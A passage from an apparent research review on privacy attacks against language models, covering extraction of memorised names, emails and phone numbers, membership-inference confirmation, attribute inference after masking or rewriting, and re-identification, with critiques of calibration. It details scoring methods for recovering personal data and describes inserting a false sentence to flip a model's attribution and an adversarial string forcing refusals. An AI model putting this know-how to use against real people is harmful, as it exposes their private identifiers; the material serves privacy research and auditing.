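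Agreement across five samples worked much better than stated confidence. For software flaws, its expected calibration error was 0.16 to 0.21, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 for stated confidence. Keeping only the 30% of items with the highest agreement raised precision for every model and type of item in the test set. With one model, precision on hacker groups rose from 32% to 50%. This helps someone decide what to check first, but half of the items kept were still wrong.

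Qian then took 45 reports where the model had been highly confident and inserted a single sentence containing a false attribution into each. The model changed its judgement in at least 95.6% of them. Repeated sampling offers little protection, because the model reads the same misleading sentence each time. Ranking by confidence also helped on a newer collection of reports, but the thresholds did not transfer, and Qian concludes that users have to set them again for each collection.

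## Experiments on identifiers memorised in training

Researchers test whether likelihood picks out real identifiers by attacking a model whose training text they have and checking each guess against that text. Most of these attacks sample candidates from the model, score each one in context and return the one with the highest score. Meng and colleagues give the example sentence "The shipment for ____ was delivered to 1234 Elm Street". In a made-up run, the sentence has a log-likelihood of −40.0 with Ana Ruiz in the blank, −40.8 with John Smith and −44.0 with Mary Jones, so the attack returns Ana Ruiz. The gap of 0.8 makes the sentence $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, times as likely with her name as with John Smith's. This ratio compares only those two names, and a wrong name can have just as large a lead if the real one is not among the candidates.

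An attacker could discard a guess when its likelihood is low or its lead over the next candidate is small. Few experiments on memorised identifiers try this. Most report how often the right answer was ranked first or among the first few, which measures the ranking but can't be used to decide which guesses to believe.

### Early attacks and R.R.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, ranked it with several scores and checked 1,800 of the highly ranked outputs. About a third of them, 604, were memorised training text. With the best combination of sampling and ranking, the share was 67%. Much of the memorised text was not personal information.

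Raw likelihood ranks dull text highly, and Carlini and colleagues tried to correct for this. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes two of their corrections. One divides the log-likelihood by the length of the text after compression, since repetitive text compresses well. The other compares the likelihood of a passage with that of its lower-case version, since a memorised passage should become much less likely without its capitals.

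Lukas and colleagues tried to recover specific identifiers rather than any memorised text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on court cases, corporate emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. Their attack used the words after the missing identifier as well as those before it, and correctly reconstructed up to ten times as many identifiers as earlier attacks. But the success rate was still low when Meng and colleagues ran the method on four newer models, where its first guess was correct between 4.3% and 19.1% of the time.

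R.R. ("recollect and rank"), the attack by Meng and colleagues, changes how the attacker collects and scores candidates. In the recollection step, the attacker gives the model the whole masked passage and tells it to repeat the passage with the blanks filled in. The attacker does this 40 times for each identifier, with a lot of randomness, and uses a tagging program to pick out the names, dates and places. Older methods show the model only the text before the blank, so "1234 Elm Street", which comes after the blank in the example, could not influence which names the model produced.

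The ranking step uses the same two losses as ordinary reference calibration, $L$ for the fine-tuned model and $L_r$ for the original one. It measures them only over the candidate and the words after it, because the words before the blank are the same for every candidate. The score is

$$C = \frac{L - (L_r + b)}{L_r + b},$$

where $b$ is a constant chosen for each type of model. With $b$ = 0 this is the usual corrected score. As $b$ grows, the reference model matters less and the ranking approaches the one from raw loss.

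On 1,500 synthetic texts from a 2024 privacy competition, R.R. had a reported average top-1 accuracy of 25.73% across the four models, although the four individual results average 25.99%. Accuracy ranged from 11% to 26% on European court judgments and from 17% to 33% on Enron emails. R.R. was about twice as accurate as earlier methods, but most of its first guesses were still wrong.

Used alone, reference calibration beat raw loss in only two of twelve combinations of model and data, by at most 0.15 percentage points. It tied in one and did worse in nine. The largest drop was for the small model Phi-3.5-Mini on the competition texts, from 22.1% to 18.8%. Simply subtracting the reference loss was worse than raw loss in all twelve.

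One likely reason is that common answers are often correct. If a correction ranks London lower because any model would guess it, London also drops for people who do live there. This suits an auditor looking for traces of the private file, but it can make an attacker miss correct answers.

The two scores also didn't always succeed on the same identifiers. For Llama 3.1 8B on the competition texts, both put the right answer first for 1,495 blanks, and only one did for another 326. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right on 30.8% of the blanks, and the blended score was right on 28.9%. Agreement between the two scores might be a good reason to trust a guess, but Meng and colleagues don't report how often they agreed on a wrong answer, which we would need to know to check this.

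R.R. was better at recovering places than people's names. Meng and colleagues suspect this is because there are fewer places to choose from, and cities like New York and Los Angeles are easy to guess. If so, part of the 25.73% comes from guessing rather than memory, and top-1 accuracy doesn't distinguish the two.

### The same attack before and after fine-tuning

Furukawa and Oprea separated guessing from memory by attacking each model twice, before and after fine-tuning. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and extended each one into a conversation involving an invented person with a name, email address, city and date of birth. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these conversations. The invented people could not have been in the original model's training data, so anything it got right about them came from general knowledge.

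The COVA attack keeps partial candidates that standard searches would discard because their first tokens look unlikely. For cities and birth dates, it also corrects for answers the model would give for anyone. It skips this correction for email addresses because the right address depends so much on the person's name that a prompt without one, like "The email is", gives no useful comparison.

The table shows how often the right answer was among the first 5 or 50 guesses when the attacker knew only the person's name.

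| Data and identifier | 5 guesses, before | 5 guesses, after | 50 guesses, before | 50 guesses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, city | 0.44% | 2.48% | 11.08% | 15.74% |
| Medical, email | 2.54% | 4.64% | 7.88% | 15.85% |
| Medical, date of birth | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.19% |
| Legal, city | 3.34% | 5.09% | 30.38% | 35.95% |
| Legal, email | 1.82% | 5.12% | 6.12% | 14.88% |
| Legal, date of birth | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.16% | 0.39% |

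Recall for cities in the legal data was 36%, but the model reached 30% before it had seen any of the data. The people in that set were concentrated in fewer cities, so common guesses were more often right. Email recall was much lower, yet at 50 guesses at least half of it appeared only after fine-tuning. Emails are therefore the better evidence of memorisation here, even though the attack found more than twice as many cities in the legal data.

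Given only a name, the attack found the right birth date roughly 0.3% of the time, which looks like chance. If birth dates are spread evenly over fifty years, 50 random guesses will include the right one about that often.

Attackers did better when they knew more about the target. In the medical data, with five guesses at an email address, fine-tuning improved results by 6.69 percentage points for an attacker who had the person's record with the identifiers removed, compared with 2.10 points for one who had only the name. Recall for birth dates within 50 guesses rose to 2.56%, well above chance.

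Larger models also leaked more. When the attacker had a short summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning lowered email recall at five guesses by 0.61 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, but raised it by 4.78 points for one with 7 billion and 13.84 points for one with 14 billion. The attack also worked through a commercial service. After fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on the medical conversations, Furukawa and Oprea recovered 4.55% of email addresses within five guesses, up from 3.18%.

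The main results start at five guesses, so they give only an upper limit on the accuracy of the first guess. Given just a name, Qwen2.5-7B can't have got the email address right on its first guess more than about 5% of the time. The comparison also measures the effect of fine-tuning only across a group. It shows that about 5.6 of the 36 percentage points for legal cities came from fine-tuning, but an attacker looking at one correct city can't tell whether the model remembered it.

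### Invented strings and copied strings

An attacker who has no masked text to start from has to decide which of the model's outputs are real, and their format is almost no help. Makhlouf and colleagues got 1,632 email-like strings from GPT-Neo-1.3B and matched 27 of them. In the same runs, the model produced an average of 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, and 15 matched a number in the Enron emails it had trained on. For both kinds of identifier, about one string in sixty matched.

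The share of generated email addresses that are verifiably real depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Given a blank email header, the small model Pythia-70M produced 379 distinct email-like strings, of which one was in the Enron data. GPT-J-6B, a much larger model, produced 4,963, of which 374 were in the data. A plausible address from GPT-J was about 28 times as likely to be verifiably real, but a reader could not have told this from the output.

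Makhlouf and colleagues also recovered identifiers more often when they were repeated in the training data. Across all their runs, they recovered 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that occurred once and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. For phone numbers, recovery rose from 1.4% of those that occurred once to 26.3% of those that occurred at least 46 times. An address that appears in every signature and quoted reply is therefore much more exposed than one mentioned once.

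The study's attacker saw only text, so the study has no likelihood scores. It would be useful to check whether the 27 matching addresses had higher likelihoods than the other 1,605 strings, and anyone could do this because the models are public.

Even an exact match may not come from memory. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, attacked chatbots in ten-turn conversations. In the main attacks, the first message was the beginning of a real Enron email, which contained almost four real addresses on average. A program searched the replies for real contact details. Between 29% and 53% of the matches were already in the model's input, so the model could have copied them. Khaderi and colleagues excluded these matches, but an audit that only compares outputs with a list of real addresses would count them as leaks.

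### When the prompt nearly contains the answer

Even after exact copies are removed, some prompts still contain most of the answer. Luo and colleagues looked for such cases in three models trained on web text, using email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens that came before an identifier in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

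In most of those successes, the prompt already contained much of the answer. On the overlap measure by Luo and colleagues, where 1 means that the prompt contains the entire answer, successful email prompts averaged 0.90 and unsuccessful ones 0.50. For phone numbers the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by only one or two digits. When Luo and colleagues kept only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language.

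Prompts built from a person's other details rarely worked. The 13-billion-parameter model gave the right email address for about 0.06% of them. Roughly 80% of the correct addresses across the three models were Gmail addresses, and most of these closely followed the person's name. The few phone numbers recovered this way were all in Russian, and in each case the digits also appeared in the person's email address.

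Luo and colleagues also found that the log-likelihood of the right answer rose strongly with overlap, and did so in nearly the same way for identifiers from test data that the models had not trained on. So even when a guess is correct, a high score may show only that the answer was easy to work out from the prompt.

Discarding every prompt with high overlap removes guesses, but it can also discard addresses that the model memorised and that are easy to guess. The near-zero success rate is therefore best read as a cautious estimate of memorisation. It also comes from general web training, where each identifier is a tiny part of the data. Luo and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models, where Furukawa and Oprea found an increase that the person's name alone can't explain.

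Another experiment by Al Sahili and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning makes a large difference. They mixed 2,000 Enron emails containing phone numbers with 14,500 others and fine-tuned two small models on all of them for three passes. They then gave each model the text before a phone number and took its most likely continuation. For numbers that appeared in one training email, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 33.5% exactly and Qwen2.5 1.5B reproduced 44.8%. For numbers repeated five times, the figures were 73.6% and 94.4%.

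Some of those emails may have contained a fax number or a similar extension, so cues could explain part of the success, but they can't easily explain why it more than doubled with repetition. A comparison with the models before fine-tuning, like the one by Furukawa and Oprea, would show how much of the 33.5% was guessable.

### Testing a guess before accepting it

Ranking picks the best candidate for each blank, but an attacker with thousands of blanks also needs to know which of these top-1 guesses to accept. A membership inference test can help, because it estimates whether a piece of text was in the training data. The attacker runs the test on each guess and keeps only those that score above a threshold.

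Al Sahili and colleagues compared eleven such scores, first for ranking and then for confirmation. They used 1,000 passages of general text that each occurred only once in the training data of GPT-Neo-1.3B. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and had it generate 20 candidates for the next 50. A candidate counted as correct only if all 50 tokens matched.

The more elaborate tests ranked candidates almost no better than plain likelihood did. With the best method of generating candidates, plain likelihood ranked the right continuation first for 50.8% of passages, and the best alternative did so for 51.0%. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, the figures were 49.0% and 49.2%. Model size mattered far more. Accuracy with plain likelihood rose from 19.8% for a model with 125 million parameters to 70.6% for one with 6 billion.

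One test, S-ReCaLL, did help with confirmation. It divides a candidate's loss on its own by its loss after the true beginning of the passage. Suppose a memorised sentence has a loss of 4.0 on its own and 0.5 after its beginning, a ratio of 8. A stock phrase might have a loss of 1.0 on its own and 0.5 after the same beginning, a ratio of 2. The ratio distinguishes the two even though their losses after the beginning are the same.

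This may also explain why the test helps with confirmation but not with ranking. Candidates for the same passage share a beginning and often much of their content, but guesses for different passages vary widely in predictability. Plain likelihood does not distinguish predictable text from memorised text.

S-ReCaLL separated right guesses from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for plain likelihood. With the threshold set to accept 5% of wrong guesses, S-ReCaLL accepted 40.9% of the right ones and likelihood accepted 37.2%. To keep 95% of the right guesses, an attacker would also have had to accept 42% of the wrong ones with S-ReCaLL, or 52% with likelihood.

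How useful this filter is depends on the share of guesses that are correct before filtering, as the base-rate formula implies. The table applies the acceptance rates at the 5% threshold to three such shares.

| Share of first guesses that are right | Precision after filtering by likelihood | Precision after filtering by S-ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|
| 51%, as in the experiment | 88% | 89% |
| 10% | 45% | 48% |
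| 1% | 7% | 8% |

Al Sahili and colleagues measured only the conditions in the first row, and the benchmark's creators chose passages that were fairly easy to extract. The other rows depend on the test working equally well on harder targets. If it does, an attacker whose first guesses are right 10% of the time would still be wrong on about half of the guesses that pass the test. The choice of test makes little difference in any row.

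Combining all the scores in a trained classifier raised AUROC to 0.91. But training the classifier requires guesses already marked right or wrong, which an attacker usually lacks.

For phone numbers in the fine-tuned models, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.91 on both Qwen and Llama. S-ReCaLL reached 0.93 on Qwen and 0.87 on Llama. A classifier based only on which words appeared in the text, without the language model, reached 0.64. Most of the discrimination therefore came from the model's own probabilities. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a personal identifier with a high score is more likely to be correct.

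Luo and colleagues got a very different result. They ran eight membership tests on passages containing email addresses, and AUROC was mostly between 0.50 and 0.60, little better than guessing. But they used the tests to distinguish real passages that were in the training data from real passages that were not, whereas Al Sahili and colleagues used them to distinguish a model's exact reproductions of passages known to be in the training data from its failed attempts.

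An attacker with a redacted training record is in the second situation. An attacker who has only found a real-looking passage and wants to know whether the model trained on it is in the first situation, and can expect little from these tests.

### How reliable membership tests are in general

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), by Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, gives further reason to be careful with a positive result. It reviews 13 well-known attacks, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Most of the original experiments used equal numbers of members (records in the training data) and non-members. Jebreel and colleagues recalculated precision, the share of flagged records that are members, assuming that only 10% of all records were members. They called an attack reliable if its precision was at least 95%. Only 16 of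 the 61 combinations met that standard, though some of the others failed because the original papers did not report the necessary figures.

An attack's precision depends on what share of the records are members. One attack on a set of small images flagged 7.3% of members and 0.1% of non-members, so its precision is 98.7% when half the records are members and 89.0% when 10% are. Reliable attacks often find very few members. One that never flagged a non-member on any of five datasets missed at least 96% of the members in each.

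All the models attacked in the 61 pairs were classifiers, and none was a language model that generates text. Most sorted images or rows of a table into categories. Two of the datasets contained text, but the models only assigned topics to it. Jebreel and colleagues leave language models to future work. The figure of 16 out of 61 is therefore a warning that precision can drop, but it can't be used to estimate how often a confirmed phone number is wrong.

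The 10% base rate doesn't apply directly either. In confirmation, the relevant base rate is the share of first guesses that are right, which was 51% for the passages from GPT-Neo's training data and between 11% and 33% for R.R. Among the email-like strings that Makhlouf and colleagues collected from GPT-Neo, the share was under 2%, as far as they could check.

### The missing calibration curve

Of the experiments described here, only those by Al Sahili and colleagues measure how well an attack's score separates right guesses from wrong ones (discrimination). They do not measure whether the score matches the probability that a guess is right (calibration).

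The other studies don't report how confidence relates to correctness. Meng and colleagues compare candidates for the same blank, but don't report whether guesses that win by a wider margin are more often right. Furukawa and Oprea compute a log-likelihood for every candidate but publish only recall. Luo and colleagues plot both success and likelihood against overlap, but not against each other.

A calibration curve would take little extra work, because most of these researchers already have the scores and the right answers. They would need separate curves for cities, email addresses and birth dates, since Furukawa and Oprea found such different rates for the three. The test should also include people who were not in the training data, since a real attacker won't always know who was.

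Without that measurement, likelihood from a fine-tuned model is a reasonable way to decide which guesses to check first, but nobody yet knows how often a name, address or number that one of these attacks scores at 90% is real.

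## Experiments on inferring personal details before and after masking

There is a calibration curve for one attack that infers personal details, although the attack doesn't use a language model. In *I Can Tell Your Secrets*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Alipay, a Chinese payment app that hosts many smaller apps for services such as shopping, taxis and fuel. They predicted seven details about each user, such as age group and car ownership, from the smaller apps the user opened and the buttons they pressed.

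Their model was a classifier with 110 million parameters. It couldn't write text, and its only output was a probability for each of two to four labels. Cai and colleagues trained it on 200 users and used another 200 to correct its confidence. The correction, called temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores $o_i$ by a constant $t$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{e^{o_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{o_j/t}}.$$

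Suppose the raw scores for "owns a car" and "owns no car" are 4 and 0. With $t$ = 1 the model is 98% confident that the user owns a car, and with $t$ = 2 it is 88% confident. The model makes the same guess in both cases, so the correction changes calibration without changing accuracy.

The test covered about 1.1 million samples of behavior from 219,426 other users. Average accuracy was 65.2%, compared with about 55% for always guessing the most common label. Guesses above 90% confidence covered 16.1% of the samples, and 95.5% of those guesses were right. About 59% of the other guesses were right.

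| Detail | Samples above 90% confidence | Accuracy on those | Users with the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 11.0% | 97.7% | 50.3% |
| Size of city | 12.0% | 97.3% | 43.4% |
| Age group | 23.9% | 98.6% | 38.0% |
| Owns property | 4.9% | 99.0% | 51.4% |
| Owns a vehicle | 14.7% | 91.9% | 79.0% |
| Married | 19.9% | 93.5% | 69.7% |
| Has children | 25.8% | 91.3% | 53.6% |

The last column is needed to interpret the others. For example, 79% of users own no vehicle, so 91.9% accuracy is only 13 points better than guessing "no vehicle" for everyone.

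Cai and colleagues also report an average correlation of 0.992 between confidence and accuracy. This doesn't prove calibration, because points close to any rising straight line have a high correlation, even if confidence doesn't match accuracy. For example, if guesses at 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% confidence were right 35%, 45%, 55%, 65% and 75% of the time, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but every group would be overconfident by 20 points.

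The accuracy at each confidence threshold is better evidence. For every detail, guesses above 90% confidence were right more than 90% of the time. Average accuracy was 88.7% with a threshold of 80% and 82.8% with a threshold of 70%, both plausible for calibrated scores.

The conditions were favorable, though, because the 200 users for the correction came from the same pool of volunteers as the test users, and fewer than 1% of the people invited had joined that pool. In Cai and colleagues' scenario, an insider would get solved cases by matching phone numbers with leaked databases. People in a leak may differ from the app's other users, so the same threshold could give a different accuracy.

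### GPT-4's certainty after rewriting

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) reports the fullest early measurement on rewritten text. In each round, one copy of GPT-4 guessed a detail about the writer of some Reddit comments, and another copy used the guess and its reasoning to rewrite the comments without the clues. Rewriting can go further than masking, for example by changing "my husband and I" to "my partner and I".

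In one of their invented comments, a school principal in Cape Town writes about beer. GPT-4 guessed South Africa, mainly because the comment contained "yebo", a Zulu word for yes. Microsoft's Azure masking tool blanked out "Belgian" and "principal" but left "yebo", and GPT-4 still guessed South Africa. After a round of rewriting removed "yebo", GPT-4's first guess became the United States.

The main test used real comments by 426 people and covered eight personal details, including age, sex, location and income. A guess was right if it matched what human annotators had inferred from the original comments, so the test included only details that a reader could infer. GPT-4 got 86.7% right on the original text, 66.3% after Azure masked it and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting.

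GPT-4 also rated its certainty in each guess from 1 to 5. The prompt defined 1 as very uncertain and based only on biases, and 5 as backed by clear evidence in the comments, but did not define the levels in between. Because no level corresponds to a rate of correct answers, the ratings can show whether GPT-4 was right more often when it was more certain (discrimination), but not whether its certainty matched its accuracy (calibration).

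After five rounds, more than 80% of the guesses had a certainty of 1 or 2. Staab and colleagues report that accuracy drops to 7.7% if they count only guesses at 3 or above, and to 19% if they also include those at 2. The 7.7% must be a share of all targets (recall) rather than of the guesses at 3 or above (precision), because accuracy rose with certainty. It therefore doesn't show that confident guesses were usually wrong.

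GPT-4's 41.6% therefore consists of about 8 points from guesses at certainty 3 or more, 11 points from guesses at 2, and 23 points from guesses at 1. An attacker who acted only on guesses at certainty 3 or more would miss four fifths of the right answers. The published figures don't give the overall precision of the guesses the attacker would keep, but they imply that it was above 38%.

GPT-4 stayed confident in some guesses because the personal detail was the subject of the text. Staab and colleagues looked at all 23 cases where it still had a certainty of 4 or 5 after three rounds. Nearly all were about sex, relationship status or education. The comments described giving birth, using dating apps or struggling with a college course load, so removing the clue would have meant removing most of the comment.

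### Guessing the commoner answer

The results for sex show that a guess can be right without much evidence. After five rounds, only 11 of 216 guesses had a certainty of 3 or more. All 11 were right, but with so few guesses, the 95% interval for their true accuracy extends down to 74%. Guesses were right 69% of the time at certainty 2 and 66% at certainty 1, so an attacker could learn almost nothing from the difference between those two levels.

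Staab and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% expected from random guessing. A better comparison would be the share of writers who belong to the more common sex, which they don't give. If two thirds of the writers were men, an attacker could get about 67% right by always answering "male".

Two published examples fit this explanation. In each, GPT-4 wrote that the comment gave no indication of gender, guessed "male" with a certainty of 1, and was right. But two examples are too few to show how common this was.

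Stereotypes are another possible explanation. Staab and colleagues describe someone who wrote about shades of lipstick. The rewriting removed every mention of the writer's sex, but GPT-4 still guessed it correctly from the topic. Unlike a default answer, this guess depended on the text and would change if the topic changed.

Reporting accuracy separately for men and women would help show whether GPT-4's low-certainty guesses defaulted to "male" or relied on stereotypes. If GPT-4 defaulted to "male", these guesses would be right for nearly all the men and wrong for nearly all the women. If it relied on stereotypes, they would be right for some of the men and some of the women.

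### Newer attackers

Newer models have had similar success against rewritten text. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as attackers to test two rewriting methods, the one from Staab and colleagues and their own, TRACE. TRACE also gives the rewriting model a list of the most revealing words and a step-by-step account of how an attacker could reach the guess. GPT-4o did the rewriting for all the results below.

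| Text | Attacker | Accuracy on original | After the method of Staab and colleagues | After TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | GPT-4o | 71.2% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Synthetic comments | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| Synthetic profiles | GPT-4o | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% |
| Synthetic profiles | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 43.9% | 34.7% |
| Real Reddit comments | GPT-4o | 78.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% |
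| Real Reddit comments | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9% | 42.9% | 32.9% |

Both attackers did about as well on real comments after the older method as GPT-4 had done in 2024. The sample was probably small, because every percentage for these comments is a multiple of 1/70, which suggests about 70 guesses. If so, the 95% interval around 41.4% runs from 31% to 53%. Both attackers are also old models, and a stronger one may find clues they missed.

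How accurately a model can guess a detail after masking depends on the number of possible answers. With the small model Llama 2 13B as the attacker, TRACE cut accuracy on location from 73.6% to 6.9% and on place of birth from 83.8% to 15.0%. Accuracy on gender fell from 79.2% to 52.8%, which is about chance, and it can hardly go lower unless the text misleads the model. Staab and colleagues found the same pattern with cities and countries. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 named the right city for 1.3% of targets but the right country for 46.1%.

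Yan and colleagues don't report how accuracy varied with certainty, so their results can't show whether newer attackers rate their right guesses as more certain than their wrong ones. They did use certainty in the rewriting, which stopped when the attacking model in the loop gave a certainty below 2, when the text stopped changing, or after five rounds.

A low rating from that model is therefore weak evidence that the clues are gone, because the rewriting continued until the rating was low. Staab and colleagues saw a small effect like this. By the fifth round, GPT-4's rewriting looked about 4 points more effective when GPT-4 tested it than when other strong models did. An audit should use a different attacker from the one that guided the rewriting.

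### Type labels and false names

The form of masking can matter as much as how many words it covers. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) ran 13 detection programs on the same documents and replaced every name that any program found. They made one version with the type label PERSON and another with realistic false names, using the same false name each time the original recurred.

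Maier and colleagues then marked one mention of a person and gave the open model gpt-oss-120B ten candidate names, one of them correct. On unmodified court judgments, the model chose the right name 99.5% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The name was still in the text, so a high score was expected, but it shows that the model could do the task.

| Documents | Accuracy with type labels | Accuracy with false names |
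|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 0.340 | 0.110 |
| News and other genres | 0.630 | 0.290 |
| Medical letters | 0.120 | 0.085 |

Some of these successes are lucky guesses. Suppose the model recognizes the person in a share $s$ of cases and otherwise picks one of the ten names at random. Its accuracy is then $s + (1-s)/10$. An accuracy of 0.340 gives $s$ = 0.27, so the model would have recognized about a quarter of the people in the court judgments with type labels. With false names, $s$ is about 0.01.

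Maier and colleagues think the difference comes from memory. The court judgments are public and the news texts have been widely copied, so the model may have seen the originals in training. A neutral label lets it recall the missing name from the surrounding facts. A false name conflicts with that memory and makes the right candidate look less likely. The results fit this explanation, since accuracy with type labels was highest for the news texts and close to chance for the medical letters, which are not public.

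However, the medical result is weak evidence that real patients are safe. Maier and colleagues had inserted invented names into letters that were already de-identified. No model could have learned to connect those names with the letters, so this test couldn't have detected whether a model had memorised a real patient's name.

The advantage of false names also depends on the attacker not knowing about them. Both versions replaced the same words, so anyone who swaps each false name for the label PERSON recovers the type-label version exactly. For the court judgments, this raises the attack's accuracy from 0.110 to 0.340. Telling the model about the scheme without changing the text raised accuracy to 0.165. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from false names misleading the model, while the identifying information stayed in the document.

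The test measured only accuracy, but false names could make confidence more misleading than type labels do. A model that treats a false name as real has a clear reason to be confident in the wrong person, as did the model that Qian misled with a single false sentence.

The list of ten candidates was also very short and always included the right name, so the results apply to an attacker who has already narrowed the search. They don't cover attackers who can look up the remaining clues on the web.

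### The same hundred names before and after

Total accuracy before and after masking doesn't show which targets the attack got right in each case. Suppose an attack tries to recover the same 100 names from the original documents and then from the masked ones, and always gives an answer. It gets 60 right before masking and 22 right after. Of those 22, it also got 20 right before masking. Its mean confidence drops from 0.85 to 0.70.

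| | Right after masking | Wrong after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Right before masking | 20 still recovered | 40 lost |
| Wrong before masking | 2 newly recovered | 38 never recovered |

Masking reduced accuracy by 38 points but mean confidence by only 15. The attack's mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 25 points before masking and by 48 points afterwards. Two thirds of the correct guesses disappeared, but someone who looked only at the confidence scores would conclude that masking had changed little.

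Masking failed for the 20 names that the attack still recovers, and an auditor should look for the clues that remain in those documents. It succeeded for the 40 names that the attack no longer recovers, although the attack now gives a wrong name for each of them and may do so confidently. The 38 names that the attack never recovered do not count toward masking's success rate, which is therefore 40 out of 60, or 67%, even though 78 of the 100 names are safe from this attack.

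The 2 newly recovered names may be lucky guesses, or masking may have removed a misleading clue. For instance, if a judgment mentions a well-known lawyer, the attack may wrongly pick that name until masking hides it. Running the attack several times on each version would show whether the new successes persist.

The mean of 0.70 also doesn't show whether confidence is still useful to the attacker. If the 22 right guesses average 0.95, then the 78 wrong ones average 0.63, and the attacker could use a high confidence threshold to pick out many of the right ones. If both groups average 0.70, confidence may not help at all. A study would have to report confidence separately for each of the four outcomes to tell these cases apart.

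Overall accuracy figures put only loose limits on how common each of the four outcomes was. In the experiment by Staab and colleagues, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 41.6%. GPT-4 could have been right both times for anywhere from 28% to 42% of targets, and right only after rewriting for up to 13%. The larger that second share, the more likely that the guesses after rewriting came from defaults and luck rather than from clues left in the text.

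A smaller test by Staab and colleagues comes closer to a paired comparison. They had GPT-4o infer personal details from medical exam questions and kept only the guesses with a certainty of 3 or more. The model gave the same answer for 63.1% of them after one round of rewriting and for 52.3% after two. The model's first guesses served as the answer key, so these figures measure how many confident guesses persisted, not how many were true, though most of the questions state details such as age outright.

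### What "unrecovered" can mean

A model used in a real attack doesn't always answer, and a missing answer can look like successful masking. The wording of the question alone can make a large difference. In *Synthesis Smuggling*, Galada, Shastri and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked two small models for the gender or age group of a simulated user who had revealed it earlier in the conversation. An open question allowed the answer "unknown", while a forced question required the model to choose one of two labels. They asked each question three times and took the majority answer.

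| Model and detail | Right with the open question | Right with the forced question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gender | 20 of 52 | 50 of 52 |
| Qwen, age group | 37 of 52 | 50 of 52 |
| Llama, gender | 45 of 52 | 51 of 52 |
| Llama, age group | 39 of 52 | 51 of 52 |

All 32 of Qwen's misses on the open question about gender were "unknown". An auditor who asked only that question would conclude that Qwen could identify the gender of 38% of these users, when it could identify 96%. The gap may differ for other models, because Galada and colleagues had fine-tuned both models tested here to pick up on gender and age. The conversations were unmasked, so the result shows only that an "unknown" doesn't mean the information is missing.

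The open question also tests whether the model abstains when a conversation contains no clue, an advantage these figures leave out. In another 48 conversations, the user was not supposed to reveal any gender, and Qwen answered "unknown" every time. The forced question, which measures what the model can infer when a clue exists, would have produced 48 baseless guesses. A study of masking needs both measurements, since masking is supposed to remove the clues.

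A refusal can be even more misleading than an "unknown". Yan and colleagues added a short string of characters to each comment, chosen by trial and error to make the attacking model reply that it could not answer. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 57.1% to zero, although every clue was still in the text. When GPT-4o first removed anything odd-looking from the text, accuracy rose to 33.9%, so the model had missed the details it now got right only because it had refused to answer.

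Yan and colleagues therefore also report a stricter measure, which treats each refusal as a random guess. If a question has $k$ possible answers, a refusal counts as $1/k$ of a success, so a refusal to guess someone's gender counts as half. By this measure, Llama 3.1's success rate was 13.5% rather than zero. The measure accounts for the fact that an attacker can always guess, but it still assumes that after a refusal the attacker can do no better than a random guess. The test with cleaned text contradicts that assumption.

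Whether a value counts as extracted also depends on the number of attempts. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) counted a private value as extracted if any of 128 samples came close to it, so a value missed in a single attempt could still count.

Sometimes the attack fails to produce a usable answer. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, asked several models to name the people in 7,673 masked Swiss court rulings. Only two small models trained on legal text re-identified anyone, and they found a single person. Many of the outputs were empty, were not names, or repeated words from the ruling. One larger model, mT0, responded as if the task were a fill-in-the-blank vocabulary exercise.

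Nyffenegger and colleagues also tried GPT-4 on the 50 rulings where other models had made the most believable guesses. It replied each time that the person was not in the text. They suggest this may reflect OpenAI's privacy training, but it could equally mean that GPT-4 didn't know who the person was. The replies would look the same either way, so this test can't show whether the masking worked.

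## Experiments on naming the person behind a text

To score a re-identification attack, researchers have to know who wrote each text, and most people who write anonymously never confirm it. Lermen and colleagues therefore anonymized accounts whose owners had already identified themselves. They found 987 people who had posted a link to their LinkedIn profile on the forum Hacker News, removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, and tested whether an attack could match the accounts to the LinkedIn profiles again. The attacker in this experiment starts from a known person's LinkedIn profile and looks for that person's account among about 89,000, whereas their web-searching agent started from a forum profile.

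### From 89,000 accounts to one

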